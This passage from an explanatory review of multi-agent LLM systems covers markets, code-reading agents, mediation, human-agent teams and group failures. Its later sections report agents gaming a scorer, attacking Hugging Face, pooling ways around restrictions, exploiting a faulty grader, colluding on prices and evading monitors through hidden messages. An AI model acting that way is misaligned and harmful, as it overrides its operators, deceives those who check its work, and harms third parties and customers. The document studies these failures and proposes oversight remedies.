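if the order meets every requirement, where *P* is the price and *V* is twice the average price of the items. If anything is missing, the customer simply loses *P*.

GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible total when the search tool returned the three best-matching businesses. The leading models did worse with an ordinary text search, but still better than a program that bought the cheapest matching dish without asking about extras. Conversation thus helped them find information the listings didn't contain.

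When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total gain fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models still contacted only a few businesses. They also accepted the first offer 60–100% of the time and almost never accepted the third. A business could gain more by answering quickly than by lowering its price.

A few lines of code in the scaffold could make a shopping agent set a deadline and rank the offers, as a contract-net manager did, so the bias may not be a lasting weakness of such markets. The models are also at least a year old, and the businesses and customers were invented. None of the agents learned from earlier sales, so the experiment couldn't show whether sellers' agents would learn to keep prices high together.

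### Agents that read each other's code

A buyer can compare offers, but it can't see whether the seller intends to keep its word. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which this is possible because the players hand over programs that act for them. Each program reads the other's code before it chooses. For the prisoner's dilemma, two lines are enough:

```
if the other program's code is identical to mine: cooperate
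otherwise: defect
```

With the payoffs for sharing road reports, two copies of this program cooperate and earn 2 points each. If one owner switches to any program with different code, the remaining copy defects and the new program earns at most 1. Neither owner can gain by switching alone, so the pair is a program equilibrium. Cooperation is possible even if the game is played only once, because the promise and the action are in the same code.

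The program is very fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy makes the other defect. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues describe a sturdier program in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026). It looks for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate, and defects if it finds none within a set length. Two such programs provably cooperate if the permitted length is great enough, even though each seems to be waiting for the other.

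*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) discusses another program, which simulates its opponent and cooperates if the opponent does. To avoid an endless chain of simulations, it cooperates without simulating with a small probability *ε*. When it meets a copy of itself, the chain eventually reaches a program that cooperates without simulating, so every program before it cooperates too.

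People had to write these programs for each game. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether language models could read and write such code. The models first had to predict whether each of 239 programs would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time, and 84% of the time when the researchers replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings.

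Agents based on the Kimi K2 model wrote programs to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma and a game about collecting coins on a grid. They could inspect the opponent's previous program and rewrite their own ten times. Agents told to deceive did not do much better than their opponents, although they exploited cooperative ones to some degree. In a simulation where more successful types spread, either cooperators or deceivers could become established in the prisoner's dilemma. In the coin game, agents told only to maximise their score took over.

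Much of the cooperation in these results may have come from repeated play rather than from reading code, since the programs mostly examined the opponent's code in the first round and later reacted to its past moves. Still, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner cite an earlier experiment in which reinforcement learners that could see each other's policies failed to settle on cooperation.

An LLM agent also can't make a promise credible by showing its own code, because its behaviour depends on billions of parameters and its current context, and nobody can yet predict what it will do by inspecting these. It can instead write a short program to act for it, as Kimi K2 did. Duclaux and colleagues studied cases in which each program has only partial information about the other. In their experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, more information led to more cooperation. They consider this cooperation a risk when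 the agents are supposed to check each other's work.

### What makes a promise credible

When agents can't read each other's code, they need another reason to keep their agreements. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares four ways to give them one.

| Arrangement | Why an agent might keep its word |
|---|---|
| Repetition | The same partner can stop cooperating in later rounds |
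| Reputation | Future partners can see what it did |
| Mediation | A third party acts for those who delegate to it, and can cooperate only if both do |
| Contract | An agent that breaks the agreement has to pay |

Repetition works only if the future matters enough. Suppose the courier and the bakery play the road-report game again with probability *δ* after each round, and stop cooperating for good after a broken promise. Keeping the promise earns 2 points in every round, for an expected total of 2/(1 − *δ*). Breaking it earns 3 points once and 1 in each later round, or 3 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*). Keeping it is at least as good when

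2/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 3 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*), which simplifies to *δ* ≥ ½.

A contract can make keeping a promise worthwhile in a single round. Suppose two agents promise to send each other reports, and the contract requires an agent that withholds its reports to give 2 points to a partner that sends them. Breaking the promise then earns 3 − 2 = 1 point instead of the 2 points for keeping it.

Tewolde and colleagues tested six models in four social dilemmas. In a single round without contracts or mediation, the models consistently acted selfishly. Contracts and mediation increased cooperation the most. Repeated play also produced cooperation, but much less when agents met new partners each round, even though they could see those partners' records. Cooperation may therefore be hard to sustain in open markets, where most agents will deal with strangers.

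Simple programs can use these arrangements too. In the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments around 1980, the winning program cooperated first and then copied its opponent's last move. But Tewolde and colleagues note that such programs and reinforcement learners have to be built for one arrangement, while the same LLM agent could read the rules of all four and play. This supports the middle reading of what language models add to keeping agreements.

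Good rules also changed the effect of competition. When Tewolde and colleagues let the more successful models spread through a population, cooperation increased. In Willis and colleagues' large groups, the same kind of pressure had spread selfishness. Under the rules Tewolde and colleagues used, cooperating could be more profitable than acting selfishly.

Someone still has to run these arrangements. A reputation system works only if its records are honest, a mediator only if both sides trust it, and a contract only if someone can collect the payment. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which Bansal and colleagues mention, covers part of this with digitally signed authorisations. These can prove that the bakery agreed to pay £36, but someone still has to check whether the flour arrived by seven.

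## People and groups of agents working together

Because LLM agents use the same language as people, a person without technical training can in principle instruct a group of agents, read its exchanges, join it and correct it. If the flour arrives late, for example, the bakery's owner can read in the messages what the two firms' agents agreed. She can also add an instruction, such as "no deliveries before seven on Sundays", and both agents can take it into account. With agents that exchanged KQML messages, she would have needed a programmer to add it.

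### From one sentence to seven hundred units

Anne, Syrkis and colleagues (2024), in *Harnessing Language for Coordination*, built HIVE, a system that lets one player command up to 2,000 units in a battle game by writing to a language model. In one scenario, the player has 350 spearmen and 350 archers and must keep 900 enemy spearmen from reaching the centre of a camp. The player asks the model to split the army among all the bridges, with archers and close-range units at each. HIVE turns this into action in five steps:

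1. It sends the model the request, a written description of the map with the coordinates of rivers, forests and bridges, and the position and health of every unit.
2. The model writes a plan in a fixed format. Here it forms nine groups, one for each bridge, with about 39 spearmen and 39 archers each.
3. The plan gives each group a target position and one of five behaviours that the researchers wrote by hand, such as attacking from long range or standing still.
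4. An ordinary program checks the plan and starts the battle. Each unit sees only 15 metres around it and follows its behaviour without consulting the model again.
5. When the units reach the goal of one stage of the plan, the program starts the next.

This plan won the battle. The units follow behaviours of a kind that game programmers have long written, and are not LLM agents. The model translates the player's order, which lets the player give a wider range of orders but doesn't add to what the units can do. For example, the units could not carry out an order to take prisoners, because no behaviour covers it.

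Anne and colleagues tested nine models on five tasks, with ten slightly different wordings of the order for each. The table shows how many of the ten battles the three best models won:

| Task | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread out to meet an attack, with archers behind spearmen | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Send each type of unit against the type it beats | 1 | 3 | 0 |
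| Follow markers that the player put on the map | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| Follow a route described in words through forests | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Defend all the bridges | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The markers probably worked so well because the model didn't have to work out positions itself. When the models had to do this, they often couldn't locate the enemy's squads in the long list of unit coordinates, and some of Claude's plans left gaps in the front line, so the two armies ended up waiting in different places. Results got worse when Anne and colleagues replaced the written description of the map with an image, and Claude's wins at the bridges fell from three to one. Small changes in wording, such as "Design a plan" instead of "Make a plan", could also produce a very different plan.

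These models date from 2024. In a preliminary test, the slightly newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet won 26 of the 50 battles, compared with 19 for its predecessor. Newer models may well do better still.

The player's advice mattered on the forest route, where Claude and GPT-4o won no battles when the order merely asked for a good strategy. But the researchers had written all the orders in advance, and those for the forest route named the woods to hide in, so the results don't show whether an ordinary player would give orders this useful. A player also couldn't correct a plan during a battle, because most models took 4 to 12 seconds to write one and an average battle lasted only 10 to 20 seconds.

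### Robots that accept corrections

*RoCo*, an earlier system for robot arms by Mandi, Jain and Song, has GPT-4 speak for each arm in a conversation before every move. The agents report what they can see and reach, and the last to speak summarises a plan. A program then checks whether the plan follows the task's rules, whether the arms can reach their targets and whether they would collide. If a check fails, the program adds the reason to each agent's prompt and the agents talk again to correct the plan. Once a plan passes, a conventional motion planner moves the arms.

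The arms attempted six tasks, 20 times each. They succeeded in 44% of runs at packing groceries and 95% at sweeping a floor, and averaged about 75% over the six tasks. The average fell to about 56% when the agents were no longer told why a plan had failed, even though they had twice as many rounds to finish. A single GPT-4 planner with all the information did better than the agents that talked to each other on four of the six tasks. Talking is therefore most useful when the information can't all be gathered in one place.

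A person then took the place of one robot. The person moved cubes from cups onto a table, and a robot arm on the other side put them in a bin. The pair succeeded in 17 of 20 runs when the person corrected the robot's mistakes in conversation, and in 13 when the person let them pass. Most mistakes came from the program that recognised objects in the camera image, and a person could spot them at a glance. With so few runs, the difference could be due to chance, but the experiment shows how a person can correct a robot's information about its surroundings using ordinary language.

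### An agent as a colleague

In office work, a person and an agent can do many of the same things, so they have to decide who does what. Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, randomly assigned 2,234 people in the United States to work with another person or with an agent based on GPT-4o. Each team had 40 minutes to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report. The agent could chat, edit the text and choose or generate images, but only the person could submit an ad.

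People working with an agent each submitted 50% more ads than people working with another person. The reported totals imply about 5.8 ads for a person with an agent and 3.8 for each member of a human pair, so a human pair still made more in total, about 7.6. The agent did part of a second person's work. Nobody in the experiment worked alone, so it doesn't show how much an agent adds to what one person can do.

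Another 1,168 people rated the ads on seven-point scales. Ads made with an agent scored 0.32 points higher for their text and 0.14 lower for their images, and their texts were more alike. Ju and Aral then ran 2,000 of the ads on the social network X, where they appeared 4.9 million times and drew 7,546 clicks. The two kinds of team did not differ significantly overall.

Working with an agent instead of a human led people to send 56% more messages and make 73% fewer direct edits to the text. Among people working with an agent, those who wrote more about the task made better ads, and those who wrote more socially made worse ones. In human pairs, more social conversation went with higher output. Ju and Aral didn't assign anyone a style of conversation, so these links may reflect differences between people rather than the effects of how they talked.

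This experiment paired one person with one agent. The teams that *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (2026) catalogues usually have several people sharing one AI system. There is much less evidence about people who work with many agents at once.

### Helping people agree

Language models can also help people coordinate with one another. The best-known example is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested it with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

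About five people each privately write a paragraph giving their opinion. One language model drafts many possible group statements. A second predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to choose which drafts to show the members. The members rank these and write criticisms of the winner. The models then produce revised statements, and the members vote again.

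To compare the machine with people, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups and made one member of each the mediator. The other members preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time. The human mediators had some training and were promised a bonus, but they weren't professionals, and the groups had no chance to criticise their statements. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no difference in how fairly the two kinds of statement summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority's view.

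The groups also moved closer together. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the shares for and against a proposal, so a split of 80% to 20% is 60 points. Using the machine raised agreement by about eight points on average, while reading one another's opinions without a mediator did not raise it. Human mediators seemed to have an effect similar to the machine's when their statements won, so the procedure may matter more than the machine.

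The first statements gave minority opinions a weight of 0.29, equal to the minority's average share of the group. After the criticisms, the weight rose to 0.36. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) points out that this holds only on average, so a particular minority is not guaranteed representation.

Tessler and colleagues repeated their study with 200 people chosen to represent the British population. Agreement rose again, and opinions shifted in a consistent direction on some questions. Support for easier asylum rules, for example, grew from 39% to 51%, while views on Brexit didn't move. The same team ran both studies, and the replication left out the expert testimony that citizens' assemblies normally hear.

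Tessler and colleagues found that choosing among drafts by predicted vote contributed most to people's approval of the statements. But *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) later reran the method in a simulation with a small model and found no clear improvement from generating fifty drafts instead of one. Language models scored the statements in this simulation, so the result is weak evidence of what people would prefer.

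Other critics question the goal or the way participants judged the machine. According to MINT Research's *Letter in Science (2025): 'AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes'*, Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg object that people may trust the machine because they misunderstand how it ranks statements. Participants knew that an algorithm had written the group statements, so a belief that algorithms are neutral could have affected their ratings. Volpe argues that Habermas himself did not think discussion should aim at consensus, according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026). Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, objects that the machine gives people a secondary role. Tessler and colleagues had already responded to part of this criticism by arguing that people who still disagree may endorse a statement because it describes their disagreement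 fairly.

Other kinds of mediation don't necessarily bring the same benefit. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups of three decided how to divide money among charities, with or without a language model taking part in the chat. Members rated their satisfaction at 4.5 on average in both cases and felt about equally well heard.

### Wider participation, narrower views

Carnegie Mellon University's *New Paper Co-authored by Tepper School Researchers* summarises an argument by Jason Burton and colleagues that language models can both strengthen and weaken a group's collective intelligence. The models can help people with different languages and backgrounds work together, and they can combine thousands of contributions into one plan. But because they learn from internet text, where some opinions are far more common than others, they may overlook minority views and create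 "a false sense of agreement".

Language models can bring more people into a discussion and narrow the range of ideas at the same time. A forum that translates every post may attract twice as many people but get a narrower range of proposals if they all use the same model to write. Ju and Aral's finding of more uniform ads fits this concern. The ads were most alike when people left more of the writing to the agent, while teams that wrote mostly about the task showed no loss of variety. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) reports a similar problem when models stand in for people.

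The Habermas Machine gives extra weight to minorities, which is evidence on the other side. But its developers trained it specifically to win the approval of a whole group, and an ordinary chatbot asked to summarise a debate has no such training. Michiel Bakker, a main developer of the machine, is one of Burton's co-authors.

### How much people can read

Even with a good mediator, people have to read and write. *Habermolt* (2026) identifies human attention as the limit on how many people can take part, and proposes agents that deliberate on their owners' behalf. Owners can edit or withdraw what their agents write, but the agents save them time only if they leave some of it unread. Supervisors of large groups of agents have the same problem.

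The agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem wrote 2.7 million messages. At ten seconds per message, one person would need 7,500 hours to read them, or nearly four years of full-time work. Reading a random sample helps find common problems. If 1% of messages contain a certain error, someone who reads 300 at random has about a 95% chance of seeing it. But if the reader needs to find one crucial message, the chance that it is among those 300 is about one in 9,000.

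People may also disagree about what they have read. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) had two people sort 68 messages from a team of people and agents according to whether or not they were syntheses. The two agreed on 62%. A common way to correct for lucky matches is Cohen's kappa,

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the share of cases in which two raters agree and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. Here *κ* was 0.22, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 51%. Two language models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, agreed with each other on 81% (*κ* = 0.61), but each matched either person only about 60% of the time. Models can sort far more messages than people can, but their agreement doesn't prove that they read messages as people do.

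Private terms make agents' messages harder to read. In Jones and Hauert's decaying text store, names such as "Ghost-Orchard" stayed in use after the system deleted the entries that introduced them, so a newcomer couldn't look up their origin. If agents exchange internal states instead of words, a supervisor can't read the exchange at all.

A model's explanation of its action may be clear but wrong. In the bridge battle, the model's explanation to the player listed ten bridges, five over one river and four over another, but the model then correctly made nine groups. A player who read only the explanation might have rejected a good plan. A sound explanation could also accompany a faulty plan.

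Checking the plan itself is therefore safer. Anne and colleagues chose a fixed format with named behaviours partly because people who can't program would find it easier to understand than code. They suggest letting the player review the plan before the battle. A plan that divides 700 units into nine groups with nine targets is quick to check. Checking the plan works in HIVE because the units can do only what the plan and their behaviours allow. An LLM agent with access to a browser and a command line can take steps that aren't in the plan, so its supervisor also needs a record of its actions.

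## Harm done by coordinated groups

Even a complete record of what each agent did may not reveal the harm done by a group, because every step can look reasonable on its own. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), Lewis Hammond and colleagues distinguish three ways in which groups of agents fail:

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | Agents want the same result, but their actions don't fit together | Two self-driving cars wait for each other at a narrow gap |
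| Conflict | Agents want different results and pursue them at one another's expense | Agents overfish a shared lake until the stock collapses |
| Collusion | Agents cooperate against the interests of those they serve or of third parties | Sellers' agents keep prices high at their customers' expense |

Better coordination prevents miscoordination and can ease conflict, but it makes collusion more effective.

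### Raising prices without a word

Sellers' programs can collude without exchanging a single message. Suppose two firms sell similar products that cost 1 to make, and a program sets each firm's price once per period. In a standard model of such a market, a firm that charges *p*₁ while its rival charges *p*₂ sells

100 e^(4(2 − *p*₁)) / ( e^(4(2 − *p*₁)) + e^(4(2 − *p*₂)) + 1 )

units. The 1 in the denominator represents customers who buy from neither firm. These are the profits for three pairs of prices:

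| Prices | First firm's profit | Second firm's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.47 | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| Both charge 1.92 | 33.7 | 33.7 |
| The first charges 1.65, the second 1.92 | 41.0 | 19.7 |

The competitive price is 1.47, where neither firm can gain by changing its price alone. A single owner of both firms would charge 1.92. Two separate firms would also do well at that price, but each could earn more for a while by undercutting the other, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose any price cut sends both firms back to 1.47 permanently, and a firm values next period's profit at *δ* times this period's. The same calculation as for repeated promises about road reports then shows that keeping the high price is worthwhile if *δ* is at least 0.39. Fear of a price war can therefore keep prices high even without an agreement.

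In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed that simple learning programs can get there by trial and error. They used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a table of estimates. Each estimate, *Q*, is the long-run profit the program expects from charging a certain price after certain recent prices. When the program has charged that price and earned a profit *π*, it replaces *Q* with

(1 − *η*) *Q* + *η* ( *π* + *δQ*′ ),

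where *η* is the speed of learning and *Q*′ is the program's highest estimate for the situation it is now in. The formula contains no instruction to cooperate, yet after long training the programs charged more than the competitive price. They also responded to a rival's price cut with lower prices of their own, and this punishment faded over several periods.

### Language models as price setters

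Firms might hesitate to use Q-learning for pricing because training is long and costly and competitors can easily exploit the resulting programs. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) asked whether language models, which need no training for a particular market, would also collude. They placed two GPT-4 agents in Calvano's market for 300 periods. Each agent saw recent prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written for itself. They instructed each agent to maximise long-run profit, but did not tell it the demand formula or that its competitor was a program.

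In half of the 42 runs, the prompt also warned the agent not to undermine profitability. In the other half, it reminded the agent that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. Prices ended up above the competitive level with both prompts. They were higher with the warning, which brought total profits close to a monopolist's. The table shows averages for the last 50 periods of some of these runs and of later ones:

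| Agents | Runs | Price | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, reminded about undercutting | 21 | 1.69 | 28.6 |
| GPT-4, same reminder, also told to prefer earlier profits | 12 | 1.69 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5.2, warned about profitability | 21 | 1.79 | 27.2 |

The instruction to prefer earlier profits made almost no difference, although an agent that gives less weight to the future should be less concerned about a price war.

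High prices alone don't prove collusion, because an agent might just be bad at finding the best price, but GPT-4 found it reliably when it had the market to itself. When it had a competitor, it tended to raise and lower its price as the competitor did, like the Q-learning programs. To test whether agents feared a price war, Fish and colleagues returned to early points in the runs and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding one. The agents then set substantially higher prices than without it. This fear is probably only part of the explanation, since just 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned a price war. Some GPT-4 agents even charged more than the monopoly price, which would reduce profits even for a cartel.

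Competition between owners might limit the problem. When an agent with the warning faced an agent with the reminder, both still charged more than the competitive price, but the one with the reminder charged less and earned more than its rival. A firm may therefore have a reason to give its agent more aggressive instructions.

Agents can collude on more than prices. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents decided how much of several products to supply and divided the market among themselves. Agents that can talk may collude openly. Fish and colleagues mention an experiment by Andon Labs in which language models had other ways to communicate and used them to collude.

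A merchant who wants to price honestly might not notice that its pricing agent is colluding. Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it would lead a merchant to collude with other sellers, and its answer was no. They quote the economist Timo Klein, who warned in 2020 that such cases could be very hard to prosecute because a firm may not know what strategy its algorithm has learned. Regulating prompts would also be difficult, since a harmless-looking phrase can change prices considerably. Regulators could instead require firms to test their agents in simulated markets, or marketplaces could change their rules so that undercutting wins more customers.

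Q-learning programs could already collude on prices, so collusion does not require language models, but language models remove the need for long training. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) adds that they can work in many settings from ordinary instructions, which makes them more plausible as real pricing agents. According to Fish and colleagues, airlines including Delta and Virgin Atlantic have recently adopted generative AI tools for pricing. But the evidence that language models collude comes from simulated markets with simple demand, not from these companies.

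### How isolated agents built an organisation

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents used an improvised message board to organise the attack on Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the three investigators found in six days at OpenAI's offices. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

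OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills in which each agent must use a specified weakness in a program to retrieve hidden data. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone. Because of a mistake, an estimated 30–40% of the target programs could not be broken into through the specified weakness, and agents given these impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat.

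On the evening of 8 July, one of these agents left a request for help in their shared software store. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had taken part in the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Within hours, the agents had found a way to work out the hidden data without solving the tasks. But they believed that an automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained it, so they started several large projects to deceive the scorer. These projects led to the attack, because the agents hoped to find information about the scorer on Hugging Face's systems. Most of what the agents organised was meant to defeat this check. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI had no such check, so the agents could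 have cheated successfully by handing in the data.

An agent that the report calls PHASEONE[big] became an important coordinator. The agent that started the board had the same task but a much smaller budget, so it sent PHASEONE[big] notes and let it take over the research. PHASEONE[big] noticed that others were duplicating work and reasoned that it should delegate, "not own everything". While it was active, it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Recipients often passed on parts of their work, and nine of 30 agents chosen at random had received an assignment that originated with PHASEONE[big]. Other agents later coordinated the attack itself and divided it into what they called lanes.

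The agents also invented rules for shared work. An agent could own a file, write HOLD to ask the others to wait, or write VETO to block a step. In one team, a file disappeared while its owner was unresponsive. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to restore it, since only the owner was supposed to write to the file. It looked at how the group had handled an earlier case, announced a countdown and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner later thanked it. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some agents began signing their messages with cryptographic keys.

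These rules didn't always work. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal, then went ahead. Another found that someone had changed its team's files despite its HOLD, so its next job would have run the wrong program. Because the group was colluding, this miscoordination may have limited the harm.

### Agents that risked their own tasks

Agents volunteered for two kinds of experiments. The first revealed information about the scorer only after the agent had submitted its answer and stopped running, so the agent could not use the information itself but could arrange for a report to reach the others. The second was likely to ruin the agent's own task permanently.

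PHASEONE[big] appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left. One agent promised to run an experiment and then tried to delay it. A teammate told the agent that its own score was already lost and that the result would help hundreds of others, and the agent apparently ran the experiment. Another agent was to proceed only if it accepted "permadeath". In an early experiment, a volunteer announced what it would try and never reported back, and the others warned everyone not to repeat it. The agent that had first proposed leaving reports about the scorer cancelled its own attempt minutes before it finished, because it judged the risk to its task too high.

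Wijk and colleagues believe the group achieved things that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have achieved alone, though nobody ran a comparison to check this. But an agent that stops when it submits its answer cannot learn what happens next, however long it has worked, so in this respect the group could do more than work faster.

### Why nearly all of them joined

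More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main part of the attack joined it, most of them quickly. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons:

| Reason | Agents |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
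| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| A way to reset the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The agents often recognised that they were acting outside their task. One acknowledged this but continued: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This resembles the conformity of agents in large populations, but Wijk and colleagues didn't test whether agents would have acted differently if fewer others had joined.

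One agent refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another refused to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines but kept using its unauthorised access. When an agent asked whether it could email a researcher to request data access, a second agent vetoed this as manipulation, and the first obeyed. An ethical objection could therefore stop a single step, but the group still continued the attack.

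No agent in the roughly 1,300 records tried to alert a human, and only three to six considered it. Some of these thought reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no easy way to do it. Some agents reported problems to the message board instead, as if it were the proper authority.

### Which abilities the attack needed

The attack depended on several abilities. Agents that arrived late could read the board and join a project, although nobody had given them a common vocabulary. The agents could divide a vague goal into assignments, build on a discovery in another agent's message and persuade a reluctant teammate. They also had to be good at breaking into computers, because a well-organised group without that skill would have achieved little.

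Criminals have long used simple programs to control thousands of machines, but people write the commands. A contract net can delegate tasks, but it can't invent a rule for what to do when an owner stops responding. The incident is therefore some of the best evidence for the strong reading of what language models add. The evidence is weaker because nearly all the agents ran on the same model, so they had more in common than agents from different developers would. A researcher also told Wijk and colleagues that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, so they may have been better prepared than the lack of instructions suggests.

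Wijk and colleagues could not establish how this behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances, because both questions were outside the agreed scope. They also had no access to the research model, so they could not test, for example, whether its agents would have reported the attack if given an easy way to do so. Many agents, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, before Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents. The reason is unclear, so the decline of the attack doesn't show that the group would have given up by itself.

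The records covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board, and about 7% contained small passages that agents had falsified as experiments. There was far too much text for the three investigators to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to analyse it. They found that it made errors and often adopted the perspective of the agents it was reading about. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but the investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from what they mention in the text. The numbers of agents and messages are therefore more reliable than the account of the agents' motives.

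A similar case occurred a few weeks earlier. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 472* that researchers found 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents had pooled their answers and shared ways around their restrictions. OpenAI has acknowledged the incident.

### Cheating and whistleblowing in one group

In a study published in September 2026, Google DeepMind researchers let agents communicate from the start. According to Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on 71 mathematical problems, from simple exercises to unsolved conjectures. They had a public board, private messages and a shared library of accepted solutions. Their instructions forbade cheating and warned that the organisers would detect it and give no credit.

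In the first 57 minutes, the group correctly solved 37 problems. Then one agent found a fault in the automatic grader that made it accept a trivial proof of a hard problem. Other agents saw the trick in the library or heard of it from teammates, and 27 minutes later the group had "solved" the remaining 34. The researchers sorted the agents by what they did:

| Group | Agents |
|---|---|
| Used the trick | 9 |
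| Hesitated, then used it | 5 |
| Refused and tried to expose it | 24 |
| Never knew about it | 62 |

Some agents that hesitated saw false proofs pass the grader and decided the warning in their instructions was a bluff. Honest work on a proof also became pointless if a rival used the trick on the same problem first, because a problem left the pool as soon as anyone "solved" it. In Willis and colleagues' simulations, selfish strategies similarly spread because they earned more than cooperative ones.

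The 24 objectors used the same channels that had spread the trick. One stopped working in protest and demanded disqualifications, while another announced on the public board that all the recent solutions were fake. Several of them, and some of the agents that had used the trick, proposed fixes to the grader. None of this stopped the cheating, because nobody was watching the complaints channel and the agents could not dispute a proof, remove it from the library or penalise the agent that had submitted it.

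About a quarter of DeepMind's agents objected, but hardly any did during the attack on Hugging Face. This may be because DeepMind's agents had a place to complain and lost credit when others cheated, while the agents attacking Hugging Face expected to benefit together. However, the two groups were also built on different models, and DeepMind's study describes a single run.

### Open channels and graduated sanctions

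DeepMind's researchers conclude that cutting agents off from one another can backfire because it "only encourages them to establish unmonitored back-channels", as quoted in The Indian Express. They recommend giving agents attractive channels that people can monitor and audit. They also want graduated sanctions, which start mild and become heavier with repeated offences, and collective-choice rules, which give members a say in making the rules. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found both in communities that had managed shared fisheries, pastures or water successfully for generations.

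In the mathematics group, one agent's challenge could have been enough to suspend a suspicious proof until someone checked it. An agent might then have lost credit for its first false proof, been barred from submitting for an hour after its second, and been removed from the group after its third. This would have made cheating less rewarding and given the agents who objected a way to act on what they knew.

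The study gives some support to these proposals. The objectors detected the fault and explained it clearly, so the open channels produced a usable warning. But the researchers didn't test sanctions or compare the group with one that had no channels. The Hugging Face incident shows that isolated agents may build their own channel. Yet most of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI started never used the message board, so stronger isolation might also have prevented the attack.

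The incident is also a warning against letting agents set all their own rules. The group that attacked Hugging Face governed itself, with owners, vetoes and respect for precedent, and it used these rules to attack more efficiently. If its active members had voted on the attack, they would probably have approved it by a large majority. Somebody outside the group therefore has to be able to impose sanctions.

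That person or program would have to act quickly. The trick in the mathematics group spread to every remaining problem in less than half an hour, and the message board received almost 600 messages and files an hour on average. Only automatic monitors can keep up with this, and GPT-5.6 Sol's mistakes in the investigation suggest that people would still have to check the monitors' warnings. Agents might also hide messages in ordinary-looking text, so a monitor that reads everything could still miss some of them. Monitoring messages doesn't help with pricing agents that communicate only through their prices, so a regulator has to watch the prices instead.

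### Agents that pose as citizens

OpenAI and DeepMind didn't want their agents to cheat, but other operators may want a group of agents to do harm. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues argue in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025) that groups of cooperating agents could manipulate public opinion on a new scale by imitating how people behave in groups. They note that language models can already produce falsehoods cheaply, and that people rate these as more human-like than falsehoods written by humans.

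Suppose someone wants to convince a town that its residents oppose repairing the Mill Road bridge. A simple program could post the same complaint from a hundred accounts, but readers and moderators would soon notice. A group of LLM agents could instead pose as a lorry driver, a parent and a retired engineer who argue about the details but all oppose the repair. The agents could remember earlier conversations and change their arguments when neighbours objected. A reader might take these for three independent opinions, although one operator controls all the agents.

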